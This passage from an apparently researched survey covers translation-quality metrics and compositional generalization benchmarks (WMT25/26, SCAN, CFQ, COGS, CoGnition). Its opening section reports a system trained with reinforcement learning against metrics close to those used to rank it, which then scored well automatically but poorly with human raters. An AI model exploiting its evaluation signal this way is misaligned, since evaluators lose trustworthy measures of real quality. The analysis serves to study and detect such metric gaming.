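Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Shy's training explains the discrepancy. Its developers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that produces several outputs for the same input and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The training scores came from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with the language model DeepSeek V3 as judge. The automatic ranking used GEMBA with other judges and a smaller version of XCOMET, so Shy had been trained to score well on metrics closely related to those used to rank it.

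To see why this inflates scores, write the metric's score for a translation $t$ as true quality plus an error:

$$m(t) = q(t) + e(t)$$

Suppose a system generates 100 candidate translations and outputs the one with the highest $m$. That candidate is probably both better than average and overrated by the metric. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected metric score is about $3.5\sigma$ above the average, but only half of that gain is an improvement in quality.

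Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it changes the model that generates the candidates. If the metric overrates a stock phrase, for example, training makes that phrase more common. The translations then become less like the ones for which the metric's builders had human ratings, and there is little reason to expect the metric's errors to stay small on them.

Averaging several metrics helps if their errors differ. But learned metrics often correlate strongly with each other, and Kocmi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their preliminary ranking. They included the metric GEMBA partly to counter the bias towards systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, but then found that some participants had trained on GEMBA as well.

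Many teams in the competition optimized their systems for metrics. Eleven reported *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, in which a system generates many candidates and picks the one that scores best, on average, when a metric compares it with the others. Nine teams mentioned using quality estimation separately. Other systems also did worse when people did the scoring, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or in choosing outputs.

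This is decent evidence, but it is observational. Shy also came first in the automatic ranking for Maasai, which used only chrF++, but people ranked it sixth. Training on XCOMET does not obviously explain that difference, though the Maasai scores are hard to interpret because even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the metric as a reward and have people score both versions.

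### Metrics outside their training distribution

A learned metric is a trained model, so the previous section's points about distribution shift apply to it too. It was trained on rated translations from particular languages, text types and translation systems. A low score on a new kind of text may mean that the translations are worse or that the metric is less accurate on that text.

WMT25 had several shifts of this kind. For instance, the metrics scored whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly established their reliability on single sentences. The most striking case was Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the dialect the task asked for. Quality estimation metrics usually get no information about which language or dialect the output should be in, so Kocmi and colleagues think they would probably fail to detect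 the error.

The individual scores for Egyptian Arabic fit this explanation. Human annotators gave GPT-4.1's translations 77.0 and Shy's 3.2, and they agreed unusually closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between them. All three learned metrics scored Shy higher, including MetricX and XCOMET, which had access to the Egyptian reference. The language-model judges scored GPT-4.1 higher, but by much smaller margins. The scores were 84.1 and 75.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 78.4 and 76.3 with Command A. The prompt for these judges names the target language, which may be why they ranked the two systems correctly.

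chrF++ has no training distribution, but it failed in a similar way on Bhojpuri. Shy scored 28.8 and another system, IRB-MT, scored 28.9. People gave Shy 1.7 and IRB-MT 59.6. Output in Hindi, a close relative of Bhojpuri that uses the same script, would produce this pattern, since the two share many character sequences.

Language-model judges can be unreliable in languages they don't support. Command A scored the Icelandic human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although annotators put that translation alone in first place, with 87.5 points against 77.6 for the best system. Command A's developers had not optimized it for Icelandic, Estonian or Serbian, and it also scored the Estonian and Serbian human translations lower than GPT-4.1 did, by 12 and 8 points. But it scored the Japanese human translation 9 points lower too, even though it supports Japanese and people also ranked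 that translation first. Missing language support is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

Metrics also disagree a lot about individual paragraphs. Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to rank all systems' translations of each paragraph, then divided the rankings into tenths. For 24% of the translations, two metrics differed by at least six tenths, so one might place a translation near the top and another below the middle. They found no consistent pattern in which metric disagreed with the others.

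The 2026 competition gives some newer evidence on which metrics to trust. The scores here are second-hand, taken from *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its own translation models, which reproduces them from the WMT26 findings on quality evaluation. Each number averages two measures of agreement with human scores, one for individual passages and one for whole systems, over eight translation directions.

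| Metric | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language-model judge, no reference | 0.830 |
| chrF | character matching | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | learned metric | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.725 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned metric | 0.681 |

chrF's lead over two learned metrics is surprising, because a year earlier Kocmi and colleagues had written that surface metrics like chrF++ and BLEU repeatedly correlate poorly with human judgements. But WMT (2026) changed the task by adding instructions to each text, for example to use a formal tone or a given glossary, and counted it as an error if a system ignored them. The older learned metrics weren't designed to check for this. The references changed too. According to WMT, they were machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. Such references may share more wording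 with the systems' output than a fresh human translation would, which could help chrF. These figures suggest that a learned metric's advantage may not hold when the task changes, but they don't show that chrF is the better metric in general.

The large language models' lead looks more solid, because it appears in both measures. At WMT25, Lavie (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that language models were strong at judging whole systems but still worse than reference-based metrics on individual segments. The 2026 findings paper, listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", in line with what Guttmann and colleagues found. However, the lead does not extend to every language-model judge, since the weakest in the table, built on the older Llama 3.3,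 scored 0.697, below chrF.

Automatic evaluators may also rank translations differently than people would. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that gave human-corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of all entrants, and translations that humans wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The corrected translations may have been better, or the evaluator may be biased toward text that began as machine output. Its developers left the explanation to the official human evaluation.

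WMT's organizers responded to the 2025 results by relying less on metrics. In 2025 the automatic ranking had decided which systems people would score, usually 18 per language pair, so a system that the metrics badly underrated might never have reached a human. For 2026, WMT planned to have people score every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Annotators would compare several translations of the same text, an approach that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) develops, and would see weaker systems less often as scoring went on. The findings paper on translation has the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", so the organizers seem to have kept to the plan.

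### Telling a worse model from a worse metric

Suppose a translation system's metric score falls from 85 on news to 75 on medical leaflets. If people score a sample from both domains on the same scale, one can split up the drop. Let $\bar m$ be the average metric score in a domain, $\bar q$ the average human score, and $b = \bar m - \bar q$ the metric's bias. Then for domains $A$ and $B$:

$$\bar m_A - \bar m_B = (\bar q_A - \bar q_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

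A metric may score a system's medical translations 10 points lower than its news translations. If people give the news translations 90 and the medical ones 89, the system did only 1 point worse on the medical text, and the other 9 points of the drop come from the metric. If they give 90 and 80, the system did 10 points worse and the metric's bias was the same for both.

If the bias changes by the same amount for every system, the metric's scores shift in the new domain but it still ranks the systems correctly. In Egyptian Arabic, the bias was very different for Shy and GPT-4.1, so the ranking was wrong as well. A check of the metric should therefore cover several systems, preferably some that were trained using the metric as a signal and some that were not.

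When human scoring is too expensive, one can test the metric by damaging some good translations from the new domain, for instance by deleting a "not", and checking whether it still scores them below the intact ones. Kocmi and colleagues ran a similar test on CometKiwi because they worried that it would give high scores to text copied from the source. It gave the human references 0.55 on average and untranslated source text 0.23. When they replaced the first half of each reference with source text, the score was 0.38, slightly lower than the 0.41 it gave when they deleted that half, so the metric didn't favor copied text. The test only covers the kinds of damage that someone thought of, and it wouldn't have revealed the problem with Arabic dialects.

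Both explanations may apply to speech. The systems at WMT25 got automatic transcripts of videos, with the option of using the original audio. The metrics compared translations with the transcript, so a system that used the audio to correct a transcription error could lose points. A drop in the metric on speech might therefore be an artefact. But the annotators, who watched the video, also gave speech the lowest scores in most languages. For Estonian, the best system scored 83.0 on news and 71.0 on speech. At least part of the drop is therefore real, although it may come from errors in speech recognition rather than in translation.

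Human scores also contain errors. A researcher who reexamined the Serbian translations found invented words that the annotators had missed and correct passages that they had marked as wrong. When a system used the Latin script where the task asked for Cyrillic, some annotators marked every word as an error, and the scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. This probably made two systems look worse at translating than they were.

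Averaging over many passages reduces some of the noise in human scores. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. With 400 passages per system, roughly the number at WMT25, independent errors of this size would leave a standard error of about 0.8 points in a system's average score. But some annotators are consistently stricter than others, and adding passages doesn't remove that difference. If one group scores the news and another scores the medical leaflets, a difference in strictness will look exactly like a failure to generalize, so the same people should score both.

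## Experiments with artificial languages

In a natural language, it is hard to design test inputs that distinguish the intended rule from competing rules, because the language has more rules and exceptions than anyone can list. It is also hard to know what a model has already seen. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a small language. They write a grammar that generates its sentences, and rules that give each sentence exactly one correct output. They then train a model from scratch on data that excludes chosen combinations, and test it on those combinations. The model has seen every part before, so an unfamiliar word can't explain a failure.

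### SCAN

SCAN, the command language from Lake and Baroni, has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands. One of the commands is "jump opposite left after walk around left". "Walk around left" means to turn left and walk, four times in a row. "Jump opposite left" means to turn left twice and then jump. "After" reverses the order of the two halves, so the correct output is:

```
LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP
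```

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, about five times each. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best variant got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. In another experiment, the variant that did best overall got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) found in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* that every input pattern and every output pattern in a random SCAN test set also occurred in training, so a random split contains little that is really new.

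The length test is much harder. The training set contains all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contains the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The variant that did best on this test averaged 20.8%. The best overall variant, which had scored 99.7% on the random split, got 13.8%, and nearly all its successes were on the shortest sequences in the test. To check whether the networks were stopping too early, Lake and Baroni told them the correct length. This raised the scores to 60.2% and 23.6% respectively, so stopping early was a large part of the first network's problem but only a small part of the second's.

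A third test introduces a new verb. The training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, while the other verbs appear in all their combinations. The test then uses commands such as "jump twice", which a person who understands "walk twice" would find trivial. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks performed very poorly on both this test and the length test. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can fail in the same way. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo ran a similar test and got accuracies of around 0–3% when the training data had few verbs.

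The new-verb test may be too harsh, because a model that has only seen "jump" by itself has little evidence that the word behaves like "walk". *Compositionality decomposed* describes a 2018 follow-up by Loula and colleagues that tested only familiar words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more systematic generalization, but still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

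*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, raises the opposite worry, that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. SCAN's actions depend little on the actions around them, whereas the words of a natural-language sentence have to fit each other. As Moisio and colleagues recount the argument, this lets simple models do well without composing meanings in any interesting way.

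### CFQ and compound divergence

SCAN's tests rely on intuition about which combinations are new enough to be difficult. To measure how new the combinations are, Keysers and colleagues (2020) built CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query that answers it. One question is "Which art director of [Stepping Sisters 1932] was a parent of [Imre Sándorházi]?" A program generated the questions and recorded every rule it used. The individual rules are the *atoms*, and combinations of rules are the *compounds*.

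A good test of composition should have nearly the same atoms in training and test, with the same frequencies, but very different compounds. To compare the frequencies in training, $P$, with those in the test, $Q$, Keysers and colleagues use a measure of similarity called the Chernoff coefficient. For each item $i$, one raises its two frequencies to powers that add up to 1 and multiplies them, and then adds up the results:

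$$C_\alpha = \sum_{i} P(i)^{\alpha} \times Q(i)^{1-\alpha}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The *compound divergence* is $1 - C_{0.1}$, computed on compound frequencies. The *atom divergence* is $1 - C_{0.5}$, computed on atom frequencies.

Suppose the questions combine two openings, "Who...?" and "Did Nolan...?", with two verbs, "direct" and "produce".

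| Combination | Share of training questions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 45% | 5% |
| Did Nolan + produce | 45% | 5% |
| Who + produce | 5% | 45% |
| Did Nolan + direct | 5% | 45% |

Each opening and each verb occurs in half of the questions in both sets, so the atom divergence is zero. For the compounds:

$$C_{0.1} = 2\,(0.45^{0.1} \times 0.05^{0.9}) + 2\,(0.05^{0.1} \times 0.45^{0.9}) \approx 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847$$

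The compound divergence is therefore about 0.15, which is low for two such different distributions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would have been 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.1$ because they thought that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. If the training set had only the first two combinations and the test set only the last two, every term would be zero and the divergence would be 1.

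CFQ itself has far more compounds, and many contain others, so the calculation weights them to avoid double counting. A random split has a compound divergence of 0. Putting the questions with the longest queries in the test set raises it to only 0.18. Keysers and colleagues searched for splits that maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02, and these reach about 0.70.

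The accuracy of three standard architectures fell sharply as the compound divergence between training and test sets rose. *-CFQ* reports that a later study found the same relationship for architectures designed for compositional generalization. These results suggested that compound divergence was a general measure of difficulty, but later work has questioned this.

### COGS and its notation

In COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, a model translates English sentences into logical forms. The Transformers and recurrent networks they trained got 96–99% right on sentences from the training distribution but only 16–35% on the generalization test, according to An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*.

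The average is low, but accuracy differs greatly between two kinds of test. In a *lexical* test, a known word appears in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject in training, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." Models often get close to 100% on these tests. In a *structural* test, a whole type of phrase appears in a new position. The training data have phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Transformers that Moisio and colleagues trained on the original data scored 0.0% on this test.

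Wu and colleagues argued in 2023, in their work on a revised benchmark called ReCOGS, that part of the failure came from the notation. The logical form for "A hedgehog ate the cake" is:

```
* cake(x4) ; hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so x2 stands for the eating, x1 for the eater and x4 for what it ate. If phrases like "on the plate" never occur in subjects during training, then x1 is never linked to such a phrase, and the notation for that phrase never comes first in the output. A model may learn these regularities as if they were rules of the language. It would then get the pizza sentence wrong even if it could work out what the sentence means.

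Wu and colleagues tested this by adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front of the sentence. Both changes vary the numbering and the order without adding new kinds of meaning. Accuracy on the structural test rose from 0% to 20.5%, which supports the argument but leaves most of the failure unexplained.

The other two structural tests in COGS provide stronger evidence that notation matters. They require variable names that never occur in the training outputs, so they are practically impossible for these models, however well the models handle the grammar. Exact match is also a problem because "A AND B" is logically the same as "B AND A", but a program that compares the two as strings will count one of them as wrong. Moisio and colleagues therefore ignored the order of the parts when they scored their models.

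The order of the parts in a logical form can still affect what the model learns. One test in SLOG, a later benchmark with the same kind of task, has questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" The logical form should contain one question mark, in the slot for the recipient. Models that had learned to write the parts in the order of the English words wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of cases. This fell to 18.1% when Moisio and colleagues used an equivalent order that named the jacket earlier.

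### More varied training data

Wu and colleagues also added a new kind of noun phrase, as in "A man painting the spaceship froze." Accuracy on the structural test rose to 82.7% when they wrote its meaning in the same notation as "a man on the spaceship", and to 24.7% when they used a separate notation. The first gain was larger because the shared notation comes close to showing the model that phrases like "on the spaceship" can occur in subjects.

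Moisio and colleagues doubted that numbering and word order explained the smaller gain. They repeated the experiment and got 32.0% accuracy, then removed the new phrases from objects and kept them only in subjects. Accuracy fell to 0.2%, though it should not have changed if the models had only needed practice with the numbering and order of subject phrases.

Their explanation is *type diversity*, meaning the number of different ways to build a given type of phrase. Suppose "a cat", "a big cat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" all occur both as subjects and as objects. This is good evidence that noun phrases form one category, and therefore that "a cat on a mat" can also be a subject. Training data with hardly any types of noun phrase provide much weaker evidence for this.

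The experiments tested the idea by adding variety to COGS in steps, with 12 random seeds for each version. The test always used sentences with phrases like "on the mat" in the subject, where they never appeared during training.

| Training data (each row includes the additions above it) | Accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original types of noun phrase | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| + "eating a bone" phrases in subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 |
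| + the same kind of phrase in objects | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| + adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| + plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| + two invented types of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The first row includes 60% more sentences than the original dataset, to match the size of the largest version, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. As a second control, the tenses add variety to verbs rather than noun phrases, and their effect was small compared with the spread between seeds. That spread is also a reason for caution about COGS results, because with a standard deviation of 18 points, one training run could easily suggest that a model mostly succeeds and another that it mostly fails.

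The researchers then made 120 versions of SCAN, with up to 90 invented verbs and similar numbers of invented structures. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to between 60% and 90% in both the lexical and structural tests. They concluded that structural generalization is not inherently harder for Transformers, and that it looked harder in COGS because COGS includes about 400 nouns but very few types of noun phrase. More variety doesn't always help, though. With 90 extra verbs in the data, adding 90 invented structures lowered accuracy on the new verb from 93% to 76%, presumably because the dataset stayed the same size and so had fewer examples of each verb.

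These results conflict with the idea that compound divergence measures difficulty. Adding invented verbs to the training set makes it less similar to the test set, which raises the divergence, but accuracy rose too. In the toy case, for example, if questions with other verbs took up half of the training data, the training frequency of all four combinations would halve and the compound divergence would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, but the test would be no harder. The conflict may be smaller than Moisio and colleagues suggest, because new verbs also increase atom divergence, and Keysers and colleagues recommend their measure for splits where atom divergence stays very low. Even so, compound divergence can't be a reliable guide to difficulty when the variety of the training data changes.

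### Meta-learning

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported more success with *meta-learning*. An ordinary SCAN network learns one language, whereas a meta-learning network trains on many small tasks with different words and meanings, and learns to work out each new task from a few examples. This gives it direct practice at the skill that the new-verb test requires.

An and Du summarize the result as showing that neural networks can reach human-like systematicity when researchers optimize them specifically for compositional skills. This is good evidence against an old argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others that such networks are associative devices that cannot capture systematic composition. But the result depends on that specific optimization, and does not imply that a network will acquire the skill from ordinary training on a single body of data.

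An and Du looked for signs of composition inside small Transformers. They trained a small extra network to predict the internal representation of a phrase such as "jump twice" from the representations of "jump" and "twice". When they added varying amounts of meaningless words to the training commands, the prediction error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Penalizing the error during training also improved accuracy ($p = 0.023$). It is less clear that the error measures composition, because they define a phrase's representation as the average of its words' representations, which a network could predict perfectly just by averaging.

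### New combinations with familiar results

A test can combine functions in a new way without requiring the model to do anything new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this with sequences of simple functions on strings. For instance, one function sorts the letters and another returns the most frequent letter. Applied to "banana", sorting and then taking the most frequent letter gives "a". The reverse order also gives "a", because sorting a single letter changes nothing. A model that has learned one of these sequences in training can get the other right without knowing how to combine functions.

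To remove this possibility, the researchers used six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with another. Different sequences of these tables almost never amount to the same overall substitution. They trained small Transformers on 80% of the sequences, using only the final outputs, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 0% for every sequence length from two to six. When they padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, accuracy became nearly perfect, because "A, do nothing, B" has the same result as "A, B, do nothing" and one of the two was often in the training data.

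With the more varied string functions, accuracy depended on how many test sequences were equivalent to a training sequence. It was close to 0% when none were and roughly 80% when all were. The definition of "equivalent" also strongly affected accuracy on sequences that counted as new because they had no equivalent in training. In one check, this accuracy was 4% when two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs. It was 84% when they had to give the same output on 95% of inputs, because many sequences that counted as new still behaved much like ones from training. A benchmark that only checks whether the exact sequence occurred in training could therefore greatly overestimate generalization.

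Models that learned to write out each intermediate result did much better, with nearly perfect accuracy on new sequences of the same length, even with the substitution tables. This makes sense, since each step then applies one familiar function. But their accuracy also fell when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training, or when the test sequences had a very different length.

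### Reinforcement learning and harnesses

Most of these experiments train a model to imitate the correct output piece by piece. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, asked whether rewarding only the finished output would work better. They first fine-tuned two pretrained language models in the usual way, and then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also appeared in the WMT competition. One version gave a reward only for an exact match, and the other gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs, were:

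| Test | Fine-tuning only | Exact-match reward | Partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CFQ, average of three high-divergence splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

The improvements are consistent but modest, and Fu and Liu don't report how much the three runs varied. Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the models few new combinations. When each model had ten attempts at every command in the length test, at least one attempt was right for 23.8% of the commands after fine-tuning alone, and for 23.8% and 24.4% after the two kinds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

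A pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, still fails most of the length test. Exact match makes the failure look more complete than it is. When the model was trained with partial credit, its outputs had the correct action in 92% of positions, but only 23% of whole sequences were correct. If each of 30 actions had an independent 92% chance of being right, only about 8% of sequences would have no mistakes. Exact match is a fair measure for someone who needs the entire sequence, but it is a poor measure of how much of the language the model has learned.

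Another approach is to change the *harness*, the program that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested several harnesses on long-text tasks that are less artificial than SCAN but have known answers. In the most successful harness, the Recursive Language Model, the text stays outside the model's prompt. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate language model call, and combines the answers.

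Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks with reinforcement learning, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training. Without a harness, the model often did better in training, but the improvement carried over poorly to the long tasks. They explain this by saying that the long tasks are *locally in-distribution*. For example, a model can classify 10,000 questions in small batches, each like a short task.

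Not every harness had this effect. With one called Pi, the model sometimes learned habits that only work on short texts, such as reading a fixed part of the text or writing out long lists by hand. "In-distribution" is used loosely here to mean prompts the model can reasonably handle, whether or not its training data included similar ones. This makes the explanation somewhat circular, although the researchers checked one task with known answers for each piece and found that the model was about equally accurate on pieces of short and long texts. In this experiment, the combination of model and harness generalizes, but the model alone may be no better with long texts than before.

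### What the results imply for large models

The same type of network can go from under 2% to over 90% on the same kind of test when its training data become more varied, so the early failures on SCAN and COGS do not show that Transformers are incapable of composition. Large language models train on far more varied text than any version of COGS. Moisio and colleagues therefore think it plausible that the difference between lexical and structural generalization is insignificant for models trained on real data, but they did not test this. They also caution that accuracy usually levels off below 100% and that their results do not show that enough variety would produce human-level composition.

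A large model's high score on an artificial-language benchmark is hard to interpret. Moisio and colleagues discuss an experiment by Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the structural test in COGS. Their training text presumably contained thousands of sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", so the structure wasn't new to them. Artificial languages are useful because researchers can control what a model has seen, and pretraining on the web removes that control.

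Researchers also disagree about what one can fairly expect of a model. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed that a test is fair only if the training data show how each rule applies to every kind of phrase it is applied to in the test. By this standard, all the structural tests in COGS are unfair. Moisio and colleagues reply that people often understand sentences whose subject has a structure they have never encountered, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a model. That seems right if the aim is to compare models with people. But a person has had a lifetime of exposure to varied language, while a small Transformer has been trained only on COGS, so a failure on COGS alone is weak evidence that the two learn differently.

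Moisio and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that different tests of compositional generalization rank models in different orders. This is a failure of convergent validity, so it would be unwise to use any one of these tests to decide which of two large models is better at composition.

Artificial languages are useful for finding causes of failure that researchers can then look for in larger models. Pruthi and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, using LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has several different programs for the same function. The model had to predict a program's output. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same functions, but barely improved when the data included none. The result held after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just associating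 names with answers. The programs differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't control, and they don't claim that equivalent programs in the training data were the only cause, but the results match what the experiments with artificial languages would predict.

An effect measured in an artificial language is unlikely to be the same size in a natural one. In SCAN, "jump" means the same thing in every command. An English sentence, however, may contain idioms, ambiguous words and irregular verbs, and the right translation of a word often depends on the words around it. To study composition under these conditions, researchers have built translation benchmarks, such as CoGnition, that also control which combinations of ordinary words a system sees in training.

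## Translation experiments with controlled training data

In these experiments, researchers train a translation system themselves, so they can check which words, phrases or language pairs it has seen. Most of the systems are small Transformers from 2021 to 2023, trained from scratch. The results are therefore about that kind of model, and researchers have repeated only some of the experiments on large language models.

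### New phrases built from familiar words

In *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) built CoGnition so that its test phrases would be difficult only because they were new. From English stories about daily life, they kept the 216,246 sentences that had at most 20 words and used only the 2,000 most frequent words. An online system translated them into Chinese, expert translators corrected the translations, and a Transformer learned from 196,246 of the sentence pairs.

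For the test, Li and colleagues combined familiar words into 2,160 phrases, such as "every smart lawyer at the store". Less than 1% of the phrases occur in the training data. Each phrase appears in five sentences, whose other words come from training sentences. Translators judged only whether the phrase was translated correctly.

The *compound translation error rate* has two versions. Per instance, the model got the phrase wrong in 27.3% of sentences. In aggregate, it got 61.6% of the phrases wrong in at least one of their five sentences. If the model always got a given phrase either right or wrong, whatever the sentence, the aggregate rate would also be 27.3%. If errors had nothing to do with the phrase, it would be

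$$1 - (1 - 0.273)^5 \approx 0.80$$

The actual figure lies well between the two, so some phrases are harder than others, but the rest of the sentence also matters a lot. Li and colleagues found more errors when it was longer or harder to parse.

The BLEU score on a random test set was 69.6 out of 100 and did not reveal this problem, probably because such new phrases are rare in a random sample. On the new-phrase test, BLEU fell to 48.7, but individual sentences with serious errors could still score well. For example, one test sentence is about a man who got sick from eating "all of the peanut butter on the ball". The model translated this as peanut butter on a sports field, and the translation still scored 61.4.

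The error rate depended strongly on the kind of phrase. It was 4.5% for phrases with just a determiner and a noun, such as "the waiter", and 36.6% for the longest phrases. Adding an adjective raised the rate by only 2.7 percentage points on average, but adding a modifier such as "he liked" raised it by 19.8. Chinese puts this modifier before the noun, so "the dog he liked" becomes something like "he-liked dog", and the model often failed to reorder the words. The frequency of individual words in the training data made little difference.

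Some of the test sentences are also strange, such as the peanut butter example. A model that prefers plausible meanings might do worse on them than on new phrases that people would write. But similar errors occur in ordinary text. Li and colleagues trained another model on standard WMT data, where "appearance" and "rate" each occur more than 27,000 times. When the model was given a sentence about a basketball player whose "appearance rate" would decline, its translation said that his looks would get worse.

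### When the rule gives the wrong translation

CoGnition leaves out metaphors and is designed to avoid words with several meanings, so translating each part and combining the results almost always works. This method often fails in ordinary language. For example, a Dutch translation of "it's raining cats and dogs" should say that it is raining hard, and the literal "het regent katten en honden" is nonsense. A system that has learned the Dutch words for "cats" and "dogs" should use them in a sentence about an animal shelter but not in this idiom.

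*The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) describes a tension between *local* and *global* compositionality. The translation of a phrase depends only on its parts under the local version, but can depend on the whole sentence under the global one, as idioms and ambiguous words require. SCAN tests only the local version, so it can't show whether a model makes exceptions when it should.

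Dankers and colleagues trained English–Dutch Transformers on datasets of three sizes (69 million sentence pairs, an eighth of that, and about one million), with five random seeds for each. They tested the models by changing the English slightly and checking whether the rest of the translation stayed the same. Because they used ordinary translation data, they didn't hold back chosen combinations as Li and colleagues had.

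Their test of *systematicity*, the ability to recombine known parts, replaced a noun or joined a sentence to a different one with "and". Their test of *substitutivity* replaced a British word with its American equivalent, such as "doughnut" with "donut", which should leave the Dutch unchanged. These are some of the results:

| Change to the English | Same translation, 1 million pairs | Same translation, 69 million pairs |
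|---|---|---|
| Different noun in the subject of a simple artificial sentence | 73% | 84% |
| Different sentence before "and", followed by a natural sentence | 25% | 47% |
| British or American word in a natural sentence | 37% | 63% |

(In the second row, only the translation of the sentence after "and" counts.)

Two different translations may be equally good, so these figures may make the models look worse than they are. Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the translations, 38% were harmless rephrasings, 16% reflected a real ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting. If these shares held for the largest models in the second row, about a fifth of the pairs would contain an error. The true figure is probably lower, because models with more training data rephrased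 more and made fewer errors.

Even so, the models were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Only 24% of the inconsistencies in the substitutivity test involved the replaced word. In one case, the models sometimes mistranslated a sentence about a king eating a doughnut, so that in Dutch he was eating a donkey.

The third test was for *overgeneralization*, which means applying a rule to an exception. It used 20 idioms that each occurred at least 200 times in the training data. One was "by heart", which Dutch expresses as "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head". Dankers and colleagues counted a translation as too literal if it contained "hart", the Dutch word for "heart".

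Early in training, the models produced little more than common Dutch words. They then translated idioms literally, and later began to memorize the correct translations. Models with less training data still translated more idioms literally at the end of training. When Dankers and colleagues surrounded the idioms with ten random words, nearly all the translations were literal, so the models needed a suitable context to recognize an idiom.

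The keyword test can't distinguish a non-literal translation of the idiom from one that drops it, since both lack the word "hart". But it clearly shows that a literal translation can be wrong. The same models were too sensitive to irrelevant context in the first two tests and often ignored relevant context in the third. A benchmark that rewards only consistent application of a rule would not detect the failure to use relevant context.

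### Splitting natural text by its word combinations

Researchers can also use natural text and control which sentences go into the training and test sets. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) used the compound divergence measure from CFQ to split European Parliament proceedings this way in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*.

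The atoms are dictionary forms of words and the grammatical relations between words. A compound is two words with their relation, such as "vigilance" as the subject of "partisan" in "Our vigilance is not partisan". An algorithm assigned sentences to training or test one at a time, keeping atom frequencies similar in the two sets while bringing the compound divergence close to a chosen value. The splits had a compound divergence of either 0.1 or 1.0, the maximum. Each training set contained about 200,000 sentences.

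Moisio and colleagues trained Transformers to translate from English into four languages. They measured generalization as the chrF++ score on the high-divergence split divided by the score on the low-divergence split, averaging each score over three versions of the split:

| Target language | Low divergence | High divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.2 | 50.1 | 0.92 |
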